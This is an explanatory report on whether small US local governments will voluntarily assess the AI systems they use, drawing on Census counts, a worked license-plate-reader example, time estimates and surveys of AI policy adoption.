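# Will Small Local Governments Carry Out Voluntary AI Risk Assessments?

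## What would an AI risk assessment ask of a small local government?

An AI risk assessment is a document describing what an AI system could do wrong, whom it could harm, and what the organisation using it will do about that. The organisation may write it before buying the system or while already using it. Businesses write these assessments, sometimes because a privacy law requires them, and since about 2019 governments have begun writing them for software they use on their residents. Canadian federal departments must complete one when they automate an administrative decision. The Dutch interior ministry has commissioned a form for public bodies. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes voluntary technical standards, issued an AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and state legislators now refer to it in their bills.

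Much of this policy assumes that each public body will examine the AI it uses. A ministry or a big city with a technology department can do that, but most public bodies in the United States are far smaller. They are townships, villages, rural counties, school districts and water districts, often with no IT employees. The best evidence on whether they will examine their AI without being required to is indirect, and comes mostly from how the same bodies treated voluntary security standards over the past decade. To interpret that record, one needs to know how small these governments are and how many hours an assessment would take.

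### How small is small

The Census Bureau's *Government Organization Summary Report* (Silva and Wintemute, 2026) lists 91,438 local governments in the United States in 2025. Of these, 38,704 were general-purpose governments, which handle services such as roads, policing and water: 3,031 counties, 19,489 municipalities and 16,184 townships. The other 52,734 had narrower responsibilities. They included 12,535 independent school districts and 40,199 special districts, which run services such as a library, a fire service or a water system. The total has stayed near 90,000 since 2007.

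About 76% of the roughly 19,500 incorporated places in the United States had fewer than 5,000 residents in 2019, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Latest City and Town Population Estimates of the Decade* (2020). Almost 42% of those small places, or roughly 6,200, had fewer than 500. Only 780 cities had 50,000 residents or more, but nearly 39% of Americans lived in them, so a policy designed for big cities can cover many people while reaching very few local governments.

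The most detailed data on money and staff come from Michigan, where the University of Michigan has surveyed every general-purpose local government since 2009. In spring 2025, officials from 1,328 of the state's 1,856 jurisdictions answered. *Michigan local governments making progress on best practices in budgeting* (Horner, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports that a majority had annual operating budgets under $1 million, including 70% of townships and 57% of villages. Only 12% of jurisdictions, mostly counties, had budgets over $10 million. In the same survey, fewer than one in five jurisdictions had a formal risk assessment policy of the ordinary kind, meaning a programme to identify events that could harm the government's property, services or employees.

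The spring 2022 wave of the survey found that only half of Michigan's local governments had any full-time employee. Among townships, 31% had one and 11% had no paid employees beyond their elected officials, according to Horner, Ivacko and Fitzpatrick (2023) in *Michigan local government leaders report increased problems with workforce recruitment, retention*. Small staffs can also miss available help. In 2023, only 15% of Michigan townships and 14% of villages felt very confident that they could keep track of state and federal grant opportunities, according to Rivkin (2023) in *Michigan's smaller local governments need help accessing state and federal grants*. An official in a village of fewer than 500 people called the lack of a professional grant writer "a large liability."

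Michigan has a great many townships. States without them rely on counties, which have more staff, so the Michigan numbers probably make the national picture for general-purpose governments look somewhat worse than it is. On the other hand, the survey leaves out school and special districts, and officials in the most stretched places are presumably the least likely to return a questionnaire. "Low-capacity local government" here means a town, township, county, school district or special district with a small budget, few staff and no dedicated IT or risk specialist.

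### How AI reaches a town hall

Employees start using some AI tools on their own. They don't need a purchase order to open a chatbot and draft a newsletter or summarise a forty-page state rule, and the town has no record of this unless somebody asks.

More AI arrives through software updates. Many business products, including ones that Colorado's state agencies already used, have gained generative AI features since the state passed its AI law in 2024, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1009 Fiscal Note* (2025). The state's IT office ended up cataloguing these systems and rating their risk after the features had been added. A town's email, accounting or permit software changes in the same way, and the clerk may well learn of the new features from a pop-up.

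A government buys the rest deliberately. Licence-plate readers, for example, photograph passing cars from the roadside, compare their plates with a list of stolen or wanted vehicles, and alert an officer when they find a match. A county might buy software that flags benefit applications for review, and a school district might buy a program that scores essays or monitors pupils' accounts for signs of trouble. These purchases involve a contract, a vendor that can be contacted and usually a vote by the governing board, while the chatbot involves only the employee who used it.

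### From a staff policy to an outside review

The least demanding form of oversight is an AI use policy, which sets rules for which AI tools staff may use and how. For example, it might forbid staff from pasting a resident's medical details into a public chatbot. A town can adapt another town's policy and adopt it in an evening. Writing one doesn't require examining any particular AI system, so a use policy is not an assessment, though officials sometimes speak as if it were.

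An AI inventory is a list of the AI systems a government uses, ideally with each system's owner and purpose. Some governments publish theirs as a register.

In the screening step, someone decides whether each system on the list materially influences decisions on people's rights, benefits, safety or liberty. If it does, it counts as a high-risk system, or under Texas law a "heightened scrutiny" system. The best-documented screening tool is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an online questionnaire last updated in May 2026, with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers add up to a raw score of at most 169, and the mitigation answers add up to at most 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may take 15% off its raw score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, places the system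 in one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact. For example, a system with a raw score of 90 scores 53% of the maximum and is in Level III, high impact. With the mitigation deduction, its score drops to 76.5, or 45%, which puts it in Level II.

Under the Canadian instructions, a person who does not know the answer to a question selects the lowest-scoring option. A federal department can usually find the answer, but a clerk in a small local government whose vendor never replies would end up with a reassuringly low score based largely on unknown answers.

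A documented assessment examines a single system in more depth. The European Union's AI Act requires the public bodies it covers to describe the process in which they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected, the specific harms those people might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what happens when something goes wrong, including how to complain. In Virginia, state agency staff complete the Commonwealth's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* form before buying or deploying a system that affects individuals, again when they change it significantly, and every year if it is high-risk.

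An organisation can complete a risk assessment without thinking the risks through. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) read ten completed copies of the Dutch human-rights assessment for algorithms, a form with 57 questions. In four, most answers were complete and reasoned. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. All ten came from five organisations that had volunteered their paperwork, so the general standard may be lower. The evaluators found that every organisation had started a real conversation about ethics, including those with poor paperwork. The opposite failure, in which an organisation produces the required document but does not follow the practice it describes, is called paper compliance.

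Outside review means that someone who did not write the assessment and does not report to its author reads it and can object. For a small town, the reviewer might be a state agency, a university, an auditor or the IT director of the next county.

### What "voluntary" means

An assessment is voluntary when a local government can skip it without losing money, permission or legal standing. If the assessment is a grant condition, the government must do it to get the money, but it can refuse the grant, and the obligation normally ends when the grant does. A legal duty applies whether or not the government takes any money. In practice, a legal duty that nobody checks may feel optional to the clerk who has to meet it, and much of the checking relies on attestation, a government's own statement that it has met a requirement.

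In Britain, central government departments must publish a record of the algorithmic tools they use, while the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages the wider public sector to do so. According to the Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025), Texas Senate Bill 1964 requires local governments to review their use of heightened-scrutiny systems, under standards that the state's IT department writes and keeps consistent with the NIST framework.

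### The two NIST frameworks

NIST's older framework, the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), dates from 2014. It is a common list of outcomes an organisation should aim for, grouped under the functions Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. A 2024 revision added a sixth function, Govern. An organisation compares its current practices with its goals and works on the gap. Nobody certifies the result, and NIST cannot punish anyone for ignoring the framework.

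The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) follows the same pattern. It has four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which NIST divides into 72 more specific outcomes, and users can pick the outcomes that fit. The main difference is that an organisation using the CSF looks mostly at its own networks and the people trying to break into them, while one using the AI RMF looks at one system at a time and the people that system affects. Those people may have no other connection to the organisation, for example if they only drove through its town.

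Suppose, then, that the clerk of a small town sits down to apply the AI RMF to the police department's plate readers.

The Govern function covers who is responsible for the system. The clerk would ask the police chief who may search the data and for what reasons, check the council's minutes for what members approved, and ask the town attorney whether state law limits how long police may keep plate records. The result could be a single page that names the chief as responsible for the system, lists the officers who may search it, and sets a council review each January.

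Map covers what the system does and whom it affects. The clerk needs the contract and a conversation with the vendor to find out where the images go, which other agencies can search them, who supplies the list of wanted vehicles, and how quickly a recovered car comes off that list. The state police may have to answer the last question. The clerk would write down the system's purpose, the flow of data and the people affected, who are all the drivers passing the camera, most of them suspected of nothing.

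Measure is the hardest for a layperson, because the vendor's figure is probably for the wrong thing. In an invented example, the vendor promises that the cameras read 99% of plates correctly, and they read 35,000 plates a week. That leaves 350 misreads, nearly all harmless because the wrong number belongs to no wanted car. But if two wanted cars pass in a week and one misread plate happens to match the list, a third of the alerts are false, and alerts lead officers to pull people over. The clerk can find the share of false alerts without any technical skill by asking officers to log every alert for two or three months and mark the wrong ones, then keeping the log in the file.

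Under Manage, the town decides what to do. It might require officers to compare the photograph with the car in front of them and confirm the listing with a dispatcher before a stop. It might also keep records for less time, check a sample of searches every quarter, and name someone to take complaints. It should also write down what would make it switch the cameras off.

A clerk can do this without a computer scientist, but needs answers from the police chief, the vendor, the attorney, the state police and the council. The clerk must also be willing to ask awkward questions of a chief who may outrank them. In Canada, the person filling in the questionnaire is supposed to consult an institutional privacy office, a legal services unit and diversity specialists, and can email a central team in Ottawa for help. A town of 4,000 has at most a part-time attorney.

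### Hours needed and hours available

No official source estimates how long all of this would take a small town, so the following example uses figures from elsewhere and fills the gaps with assumptions.

The town has 4,000 residents and twelve employees: four police officers, five people in public works and water, and three in the office. It uses six products that contain AI. Four are office tools: a chatbot, an email and document suite with a built-in assistant, a program that drafts meeting minutes, and an automated helper on the utility-billing page. The other two, license plate readers and hiring software that ranks applicants, both count as high-risk. If the three office staff can together spare two hours a week for work that isn't legally required or requested by a resident at the counter, they have 100 hours over a fifty-week year.

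Screening is the lightest task. According to the OECD's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page, the Canadian questionnaire took at least 35 minutes in 2019, when it had about 60 questions. It now has 106, which would take about an hour at the same pace. If finding the contract and reaching the vendor take another three hours per product, screening six products would take 24 hours.

For a short documented assessment, the Dutch form offers the most usable timetable. Its 2026 edition, *IAMA* (2026), suggests two sessions of two hours and a closing session of one hour, with legal research in between. This estimate assumes that the clerk, the head of the department concerned, the town attorney and an IT contractor attend every session, and that the clerk spends five more hours preparing and writing up and the attorney five on research. Each assessment would then take 30 person-hours, 15 from the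 town's own staff and 15 from outsiders it has to pay. The estimate is probably optimistic. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) followed fifteen Dutch government bodies through the earlier edition of the form. According to a summary by Digital Government, a Dutch government website, participants ended up more positive than they had expected, but some found the process time-consuming and had trouble involving people from every necessary role.

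The nearest official estimate for full assessments covers businesses. California's privacy regulator estimated that its draft rules on risk assessments would take each firm 120 hours, or $6,768 (CPPA, 2024). This figure is low in one respect, because it covers only the organising and record-keeping that the new rules would add. The agency assumed that firms already had to know the substance, and it noted that complete assessments typically take months and involve several employees. The figure may be high for a town in other respects. The firms are mostly larger and have more data to describe, and the agency expected most of the cost to fall on a firm's first assessment. The agency also cut back the draft in May 2025, which was projected to lower the first-year cost of the whole package by 64%, according to the National Law Review (2025).

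| Task | Hours per product | All six products | The two high-risk products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 4 | 24 | 8 |
| Short assessment, town staff | 15 | 90 | 30 |
| Short assessment, paid outsiders | 15 | 90 | 30 |
| Full assessment | 120 | 720 | 240 |

The sensible route, screening every system and then writing short assessments of the plate readers and the hiring software, takes 54 of the town's 100 spare staff hours for the year. Adopting a use policy adds ten hours (again an assumption), bringing the total to about two-thirds of the spare time. The town would also have legal fees. If its attorney charges $200 an hour, roughly twice the average lawyer's wage in the Californian calculation, ten hours on each of the two systems would cost $4,000, not including the IT contractor's fees. The CPPA expected later years to cost 15% to 30% of the first, which here would mean about eight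 to sixteen staff hours to keep the assessments current.

Anything more ambitious would not fit into a year's spare time. Short assessments of all six products would take 114 hours, including the screening. Full assessments of just the two high-risk systems would take nearly two and a half years of spare time, and full assessments of all six products would take more than seven.

The weakest assumption in this arithmetic is the 100 available hours. With half as many, even the sensible route would not fit, though screening still would. The example town is also better staffed than most jurisdictions in Michigan, where half have no full-time employee. For a township clerk who works ten hours a week, 24 hours of screening would take all of their working time for about two and a half weeks.

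State governments have estimated what the work would cost them, and the figures are large compared with a small town's budget. In Virginia, a 2025 bill would have set rules for high-risk AI in public bodies. The State Police said they would need one more IT specialist to handle the reporting, at about $194,000 a year, according to the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025). That is about a fifth of a $1 million municipal budget. The state's IT agency had nobody with enough AI expertise and asked for 3.5 more positions, which the department cut to 2.5 in a revised statement a month later. In Colorado, the IT office estimated that reviewing all statewide systems would take 33 staff and $5.4 million a year.

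Agencies have an incentive to overstate their staffing needs when a new law lets them request positions. Colorado's judicial branch requested seven positions for the state's AI law, mainly because its probation division uses a case-management system that assigns risk scores to people on probation. The legislature's budget committee funded half a position. Colorado Legislative Council Staff also declined to attribute the IT office's 33 positions to the bill it was reviewing. These figures are therefore better evidence of how unprepared large agencies felt than of what the work costs.

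The cost to local governments has not been estimated. In Texas, the Legislative Budget Board itemised ten new state employees and called the effect on local governments "indeterminate". Virginia's bill left the matter to a work group studying whether local governments could comply. A 2024 letter to two state senators, posted by VACo (2024), Virginia's association of counties, complained that the draft legislation gave local governments no explicit seat on the state's AI work group.

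### How much is enough

Whether a small government should do any of this beyond the use policy is in dispute, and the disagreement is mostly about proportion.

The case for doing little starts with staff time. Four of the six products in the example are office tools, and an employee reads the chatbot's newsletter drafts before they go out. Scoring the minute-taking software on 106 questions would take time away from assessing the plate readers. A body that has to assess everything will soon learn to fill forms with keywords, as some of the Dutch ones did. The National Academies' *Strategies for Integrating AI into State and Local Government Decision Making* (2025) takes a moderate version of this position. It recommends the AI RMF, or a toolkit from the National League of Cities, for systems that are high-impact or face the public, and streamlined guidelines for low-risk tools. Blijden and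 colleagues also advised a shorter Dutch form, preceded by a quick scan to establish whether an organisation needs the long one, so that it can use its limited capacity where the need is greatest.

A Colorado bill from August 2025, which died in committee, would have exempted every local government with fewer than 100,000 residents from the state's AI law. Nationally, 96% of incorporated places have fewer than 50,000 residents.

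The case against exempting small governments is that their decisions can affect a person as seriously as those of larger ones. Small towns have police forces, rural counties may handle benefits, and a school district with 300 pupils still decides who gets disciplined and who gets extra help. A driver pulled over because of a misread plate is no better off in a town of 4,000 than in a large city. If anything, the driver is worse off in the small town, which is less likely to have an internal auditor who might notice a pattern of such errors.

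The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Few people want a full assessment of a spell-checker, and few would defend buying plate readers with only a one-page chatbot policy in place. They disagree mainly about whether a small government can tell which systems need a full assessment without doing part of one. In Colorado, even state agencies with lawyers and IT staff reached different conclusions about which of their own systems the law covered, which suggests small governments would struggle. A system's risk can also change. A chatbot that drafts the newsletter can later draft a letter refusing someone a permit, and an update can add applicant ranking to payroll software that a clerk correctly judged harmless a year earlier.

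A proportionate approach therefore depends on screening. A short policy may well be enough for the town's four office tools, but someone has to check all six products to identify those four, and check again when the software changes. In the worked example, the first screening takes 24 hours, about a quarter of the time the office can spare in a year.

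## What are small local governments doing about AI now?

Many employees of small local governments already use AI at work, and most of those governments have no written rules about it. There is almost no information on whether these governments list or assess their AI systems. About ten organisations have surveyed American local officials or employees on AI since 2024. Most of the samples are small and self-selected, and the questions differ so much that two figures for "AI use" can describe different things.

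### Who uses AI, and for what

The survey closest to the town of 4,000 in the worked example comes from Pennsylvania, where nearly 90% of the 2,555 municipalities have fewer than 10,000 residents. *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) reports answers from 35 people, mostly senior staff of townships and boroughs with 5,000 to 20,000 residents. The University of Pittsburgh worked on it with a nonprofit that trains local officials. Two-thirds of the respondents used generative AI for work at least once a month, mostly to write, summarise and take meeting notes. A handful mentioned surveillance and identification. More than half said their workplace had rolled out an enterprise tool such as Microsoft Copilot, but over a quarter were also using free personal accounts for work, where the town can't see what they paste in.

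Silva and her co-authors acknowledge that 35 volunteers cannot represent a state. People who use ChatGPT every week are also presumably more likely to open a questionnaire about AI than colleagues who have never used it.

Officials in New York reported less use a year earlier. For *What Municipalities Really Want*, Croce and Siddiki (2025) surveyed 52 municipal leaders, a large share of them from rural towns and villages. One-third said their municipality used AI tools, according to *New Research*, a summary by the state's association of counties (NYSAC). The leaders were moderately comfortable with AI that gives residents information and much less comfortable with AI in deliberation or decisions, and rural officials were warier than the others. Some of the difference from Pennsylvania is probably because officials there reported their own AI use, while those in New York reported their municipality's,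 and a mayor may well not know that a clerk uses AI.

A larger survey by MissionSquare Research Institute, which covered how about 2,000 state and local employees across the country use AI, had similar results. The institute's researcher Gerald Young described them in *AI in Local Government*, an interview published by the International City/County Management Association (ICMA), the professional body for city and county managers. More than half of respondents said using AI was their team's own preference, and about a third said their employer had told them to use it. About 60% had received no training from their employer, and 28% said people rarely or never reviewed the AI's results. The sample includes employees of state governments, which are much bigger than townships, so conditions in small places could be worse.

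Reported use is much lower for AI that residents deal with directly. *Polarization in America* (2025), by the research nonprofit CivicPulse, surveyed elected officials drawn at random from all municipalities, townships and counties with at least 1,000 residents, and from school boards. It received 1,399 responses in September and October 2025. Only 3% said their community used chatbots or AI assistants for residents' requests, and 22% thought such tools could help civic participation. This survey has the best sampling method of those cited here, though elected officials are not the best source on what office staff do. In most small places, then, AI seems to be a back-office tool, and a mistake reaches a resident only if an employee passes it on. That would make it low-risk in most screenings, if somebody reviews the output.

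### Why the share with a policy runs from 9% to 33%

The most quoted figure is also the oldest, and comes from an ICMA survey of local governments in April and May 2024. The survey received 635 responses, the vast majority from chief administrators or their deputies. About 41% of respondents worked for communities of 5,000 to 24,999 people and 10% for communities under 2,500. ICMA's *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government* (2024) reports that 9% had an organisation-wide AI policy or strategy, 10% had hired or appointed staff to guide AI, and 0.6% had a governing body that had passed a resolution on AI. The survey listed six such steps, and 69% of respondents selected none of them.

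These figures still circulate as if they were new. *How NLC's AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI* (Jordan, 2026), published in May 2026 by the National League of Cities, an association of municipal governments, reports that 9% of local governments have formal AI policies and 10% have AI personnel. It gives no date for either figure, and both match ICMA's results from two years before. It also reports that 38% of local technology leaders feel unprepared to use AI safely, which matches the result of a summer 2024 survey by the Public Technology Institute, covered in American City & County's *Are local governments prepared for AI?* (2024). The League is almost certainly repeating old data, so its article is no evidence that policy adoption has not grown.

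The highest figure in the range comes from Tyler Technologies, which sells software to local governments and heard from 54 municipal officials in 26 states and the District of Columbia. *AI at the Local Level* (Grace, 2026) reports that 33% had a defined AI policy or governance framework, 30% were developing one, 19% relied on informal practices and 15% had no guidance. Tyler has an interest in showing that cities are getting ready to buy, and its article ends with advice for technology providers. The article doesn't say how large the cities were or how Tyler found them. ICMA's republished version changes "cities" to "local governments", which widens the claim even though the sample is the same.

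The 33% is 18 of 54 cities. Sampling error alone would put the true share between about 21% and 46%, and the figure has a larger problem than sampling error.

Wording matters more, since a reader could report Tyler's own results as one-third of cities with a policy, 63% with a policy finished or under way, or about four-fifths with some kind of guidance. In July and August 2024, only weeks after ICMA's survey closed, the Public Technology Institute surveyed more than 200 local government IT executives, and 53% said they were developing AI policies and frameworks. This doesn't conflict with ICMA's result, because a government can be "developing" a policy for years, and the Institute surveyed governments with IT executives, which most townships never have.

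The size of the government matters too. *AI Adoption in Ohio's Local Health Districts* (Schott and Warner, 2026) reports on a February 2026 survey by the Association of Ohio Health Commissioners, which 54 of the state's 111 local health districts answered. Most surveys leave out special-purpose bodies like these. Of the districts that answered, 83% knew of AI use among their staff and 28% had a written AI policy, and both were less common in smaller districts. By contrast, New York's counties have big workforces and an association that circulates sample policies. NYSAC's *New York County AI and GenAI Productivity Survey* (2026) covered 299 employees in 29 counties and counted 18 counties with AI policies. If all 18 were among the 29, that is 62%.

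The Ohio data also show that districts without a written AI policy can still have rules about AI. In 93% of the districts, staff were not allowed to use AI tools with sensitive or protected data, but only 28% had a written policy. At least 65% therefore relied on an unwritten rule to address the most obvious danger, as small offices often do. But an unwritten rule depends on the person who gave it, and a third of the districts had no one clearly responsible for decisions about AI.

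Some of the rise since 2024 is surely real. The best evidence comes from England, where the Local Government Association gave councils the same questionnaire twice, about a year apart. Its *State of the Sector* (2025) reports that the share using a specific AI policy to manage risk rose 13 percentage points to 41%. The true rise may have been larger, because 31 of the 104 responses in the second round were carried over from the first.

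English councils are much bigger than American towns. Even districts, the smallest of the main types, usually serve tens of thousands of people and have a head of IT to receive the questionnaire. Districts still responded least often, at 24%, compared with 47% of metropolitan councils. Of the respondents, 95% were using or exploring AI. To manage its risks, 49% relied on existing policies and 38% had named a senior responsible owner. UKAuthority's *County councils face barriers in deploying AI* reports that in a separate survey of 37 county and unitary authorities, 85% were using AI and the rest were trialling or considering it.

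Size is only part of the explanation. *AI Readiness of UK Local Authorities 2025*, a Heriot-Watt University study of 208 UK councils, found that the strongest drivers of progress were leadership ambition, governance discipline, a clear digital strategy and data capability. But every council in that study has enough staff for ambition to make a difference, unlike a township with a part-time clerk.

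| Survey | When | Who answered | AI use | AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMA | April–May 2024 | 635 local governments, 10% under 2,500 people | 49%, including smart meters | 9% |
| Local Government Association | Dec 2024–Feb 2025 | 104 English councils | 95% using or exploring | 41% |
| Croce and Siddiki | Published Sept 2025 | 52 New York municipal leaders, many rural | One-third | No figure |
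| CivicPulse | Sept–Oct 2025 | 1,399 elected officials, places of 1,000 or more and school boards | 3%, for residents' requests only | No figure |
| NYSAC | Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | 299 employees of 29 New York counties | 63% of employees | 18 counties |
| Schott and Warner | February 2026 | 54 Ohio health districts | 83% | 28% |
| Grace (vendor) | Published March 2026 | 54 municipal officials, sizes not given | 44% experimenting with generative AI | 33% |
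| Silva and colleagues | Published July 2026 | 35 Pennsylvania staff, mostly places of 5,000–20,000 | Two-thirds, at least monthly | A minority |

A fair guess for the share of towns under 10,000 people with an AI policy in late 2026 is between a tenth and a quarter. In the Ohio survey, 28% of the health districts that responded, or about 15, had a policy. If none of the 57 districts that didn't respond had one, the statewide share would be 14%, and if they resembled the respondents, it would be 28%. The true share likely lies in between, because districts keen enough on AI to answer are probably ahead of the others. The estimate for towns is somewhat lower because they generally have fewer staff than a health district. It also fits the finding that most of the Pennsylvania respondents had no policy.

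### Inventories and assessments

None of the American surveys gives the share of governments that keep an AI inventory. The closest evidence comes from ICMA's survey, which let respondents describe other steps they had taken. Of the 67 who did, some apparently mentioned AI registries, since ICMA's summary of the comments lists them among many other things. That suggests a few governments out of more than 600 have one. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026), a study of AI at the federal, state and municipal levels, concludes that municipalities generally lack mandatory algorithm registries and standardised impact assessments. It covers large and mid-sized cities, where one would expect to find these first.

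A list is also hard to compile because the official who would do it often doesn't know what other departments run. The best evidence on this comes from the spring 2024 wave of a Michigan survey of local governments. Researchers asked sheriffs, police chiefs, and local government officials in places that pay for policing what technology their police used or might soon adopt. *Michigan local leaders report significant increases in police surveillance technology use* (Horner, Walthall and colleagues, 2025) reports that 26% of the police leaders said their agency already used automated plate readers, 10% facial recognition, and 3% predictive tools. Another 40% expected to adopt plate readers soon. Among the local government officials, 36% couldn't say whether their police used or would use plate readers, 44% couldn't say for facial recognition, and 51% couldn't say for predictive tools.

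These are the systems most likely to count as high-risk, and between a third and a half of the people formally responsible for them were unsure whether their governments had them. Part of that uncertainty is reasonable because it is about the future. Some of these governments also contract with a sheriff or a neighbouring town for policing and never see the equipment list. Either way, the clerk would first have to talk to the police chief.

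Local governments are still being advised to start an inventory of the AI they use. *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (September 2026), published on the University of North Carolina's local government blog, Coates' Canons, noted that many local governments had no AI policy or guidelines and suggested that they might begin by asking staff what tools they use. It also suggested asking whether anyone uses AI to classify, prioritise or make decisions about people. A town that asked each department head only that question would have done most of the screening step.

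The American surveys publish no figures on assessments of particular AI systems, and ICMA's tables show that ICMA did not ask about them. The closest question is in the Ohio survey, which found that 48% of the health districts had no formal IT or legal approval for AI use, so perhaps half had some kind of check. But IT or legal approval normally covers security, confidentiality and contract terms, and a reviewer can approve a tool on all three without considering whom its mistakes would hurt.

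The policy figures can still give a rough ceiling. Adopting a use policy takes far less work than assessing even one system, so a government without a policy is unlikely to have written an assessment. The share of small governments with at least one written assessment is therefore probably below the share with a policy, and so below about a quarter. Few Michigan local governments had a formal risk assessment policy even for ordinary hazards, which is another reason to expect a low number. How far the true share falls below the ceiling is guesswork. If a third of the small governments with a policy had also assessed a system, which seems generous, the share would be between 3% and 8%.

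Some governments examine AI without calling it that. A school district may run a privacy review on every app it buys, including some that contain AI. The town of Chapel Hill, North Carolina, requires staff to take any AI service, even a free one, through its ordinary software approval process, according to Coates' Canons. A town with such a process but no AI policy would count as doing nothing in most of these surveys. This undercount matters more for school districts and for towns with an IT department than for townships, which rarely have a software approval process. Because these reviews tend to be about data security, most would not meet the definition of an AI risk assessment without some further work on how the AI affects people.

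### The places nobody has asked

Alton Henley, a business dean at Montgomery College in Maryland, writes in Route Fifty's *While Washington talks AI, 16,000 small towns are on their own* that only 12 responses to ICMA's survey came from communities with fewer than 5,000 people. Eleven of them (92%) used AI, and ten (83%) called it a priority.

Henley's claim does not fit ICMA's summary. If 10% of the 635 respondents came from places with under 2,500 residents, there were about 60 of them, not counting any from towns between 2,500 and 5,000. In the whole sample, 49% reported using AI and 33% gave it a high or moderate priority, so Henley's small towns would have been nearly twice as keen on AI as everybody else. Henley may have used a different portion of the data. ICMA's published tables deserve more trust, but Henley's broader point still holds. Even 60 towns give a margin of error of about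 13 points, and they would have to represent some 14,000 municipalities with fewer than 5,000 residents.

Henley also explains why small governments are missing from surveys. Professional associations survey their members, and most small towns don't belong. Questionnaires go by email to city managers, but many small towns don't employ one, and some small governments barely use email. The small governments that do answer tend to have a professional manager with time to spare.

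Better sampling solves only part of this. CivicPulse sampled at random, but only from places with at least 1,000 people. Henley counts over 10,000 municipalities smaller than that, more than half of all municipalities in the country. The Pennsylvania respondents mostly came from places with more than 5,000 people. There is almost no evidence about a village of 400.

The gap probably makes the surveys overstate how common AI policies are, because a town without a manager or an IT contractor is less likely to have written one. The effect on estimates of AI use is less certain. The smaller Ohio health districts were less likely to have taken up AI, but a clerk who works alone has more reason than most to let a chatbot draft the minutes. If AI use is nearly as common in the smallest places as elsewhere and policies are much rarer, the surveys understate the difference between the share of governments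 using AI and the share with a policy.

Small governments can be surveyed. The Michigan survey, which includes townships with no employees, had a 72% response rate in spring 2025 (Karoub, *Local officials in Michigan report plummeting engagement with residents despite myriad methods*). All eleven AI questions in its spring 2026 questionnaire (CLOSUP, *Local Government Fiscal Tracking Survey*, 2026) concern data centres rather than the government's own use of AI, including whether a developer has approached the jurisdiction, whether it has a zoning ordinance, and what residents think. Data centres are surely the more pressing subject for a township facing a developer with a site plan. Henley estimates that a proper national study of small towns would cost about $200,000 and take nine months. Adding two or three questions to Michigan's next survey would cost far less and would cover one state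 well.

### What officials say they lack

Respondents to ICMA's survey could choose up to three barriers to adopting AI. The most common was a lack of awareness or understanding (77%), followed by too few trained staff (53%), the absence of policies and procedures (41%) and insufficient funding (40%). Only 10% chose a lack of support from elected officials. In Tyler's survey, 63% of municipal respondents named limited expertise or staffing, 52% named uncertainty about ethics or the law, and 41% named money. In Pennsylvania, half named a lack of staff expertise and 38% named the budget. The three organisations surveyed different people over two years, and in each survey a lack of knowledge or staff ranked above a lack of money.

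English councils cited funding most often (62%), followed by staff capabilities (56%) and staff capacity (52%). The contrast may not matter much, since a council with more money could hire the staff it lacks.

These surveys mostly asked what stops a government from adopting AI. Tyler asked about adopting or scaling it, and only the Pennsylvania survey asked about responsible adoption. None asked why a government had not assessed a system it already had, so the answers need careful reading. A manager who wants training to get more out of Copilot might tick "lack of expertise", but so might a clerk who has two spare hours a week and a plate-reader contract nobody has read, and their problems are different.

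Low priority may matter as much as low capacity. In ICMA's 2024 survey, two-thirds of respondents gave AI a low priority or none. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and about 500 in 2023. In them, 57% thought their government unlikely to face AI-related decisions in the next few years, and 52% would not have felt adequately informed to make them. Those answers date from the first months of ChatGPT or earlier, and many of these officials have probably had to make a decision about AI since. But the indifference has persisted. In the 2026 Pennsylvania survey, the largest group, around two-fifths, described their leaders' attitude to AI as neutral or unclear. About a fifth had leaders who actively encouraged it, and only two respondents had leaders who discouraged it.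 Employees in the neutral group are in effect allowed to use AI but not told to check it.

Someone also has to be responsible for the task. Among the IT executives in the Public Technology Institute's survey, 63% said nobody had sole charge of coordinating AI and reported no shared arrangement. A third of the Ohio health districts had no clear decision-maker. Naming a responsible person, which is part of the AI RMF's Govern function, takes no technical knowledge.

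The Pennsylvania respondents mostly wanted to see how nearby governments use AI and to get basic training for everyday office work. Ohio's health districts were most interested in practical examples from public health. Both groups were more interested in help with using AI than with assessing it. The Ohio districts' association then held three online sessions, which more than 450 people attended. It is also writing a model policy and a tool for judging vendors. The vendor tool is closer to a risk assessment than anything the districts had asked for.

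In Pennsylvania, written guidance ranked well below live contact with peers, and Silva and her co-authors conclude that local governments do not want another framework. Still, more than half of the respondents without a policy said that one would be valuable. That is encouraging, but saying so in a survey does not commit them to writing one, and a policy is the easiest of the four steps.

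## Do better-staffed governments complete AI assessments?

State departments, national ministries and big cities have the lawyers, IT staff and privacy officers that a township lacks. Since 2021, legislatures and central offices have asked or required many of them to list the AI and algorithms they use, and sometimes to assess them. If these better-staffed governments don't complete the work, a part-time township clerk is unlikely to complete it without help.

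An organisation may report nothing, decide that its system falls outside the rule, or fill in the form and carry on as before. Most large organisations now report, though usually late and after someone chased them. The other two failures are harder to see from outside.

### Reporting nothing

A 2023 California law requires the state's technology department to compile a yearly list of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies. These systems assist or replace human decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on someone's education, job or health care. For the first round, the department wrote to 204 agencies and sent weekly reminders. According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 agencies answered, and none reported a high-risk system.

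That was wrong. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that California used algorithms to predict whether prisoners would reoffend and that a predictive tool had caused 600,000 people to lose their unemployment benefits, at least temporarily. The corrections department had used COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores prisoners, for at least a decade. Both the corrections department and the unemployment agency are listed as having answered the survey.

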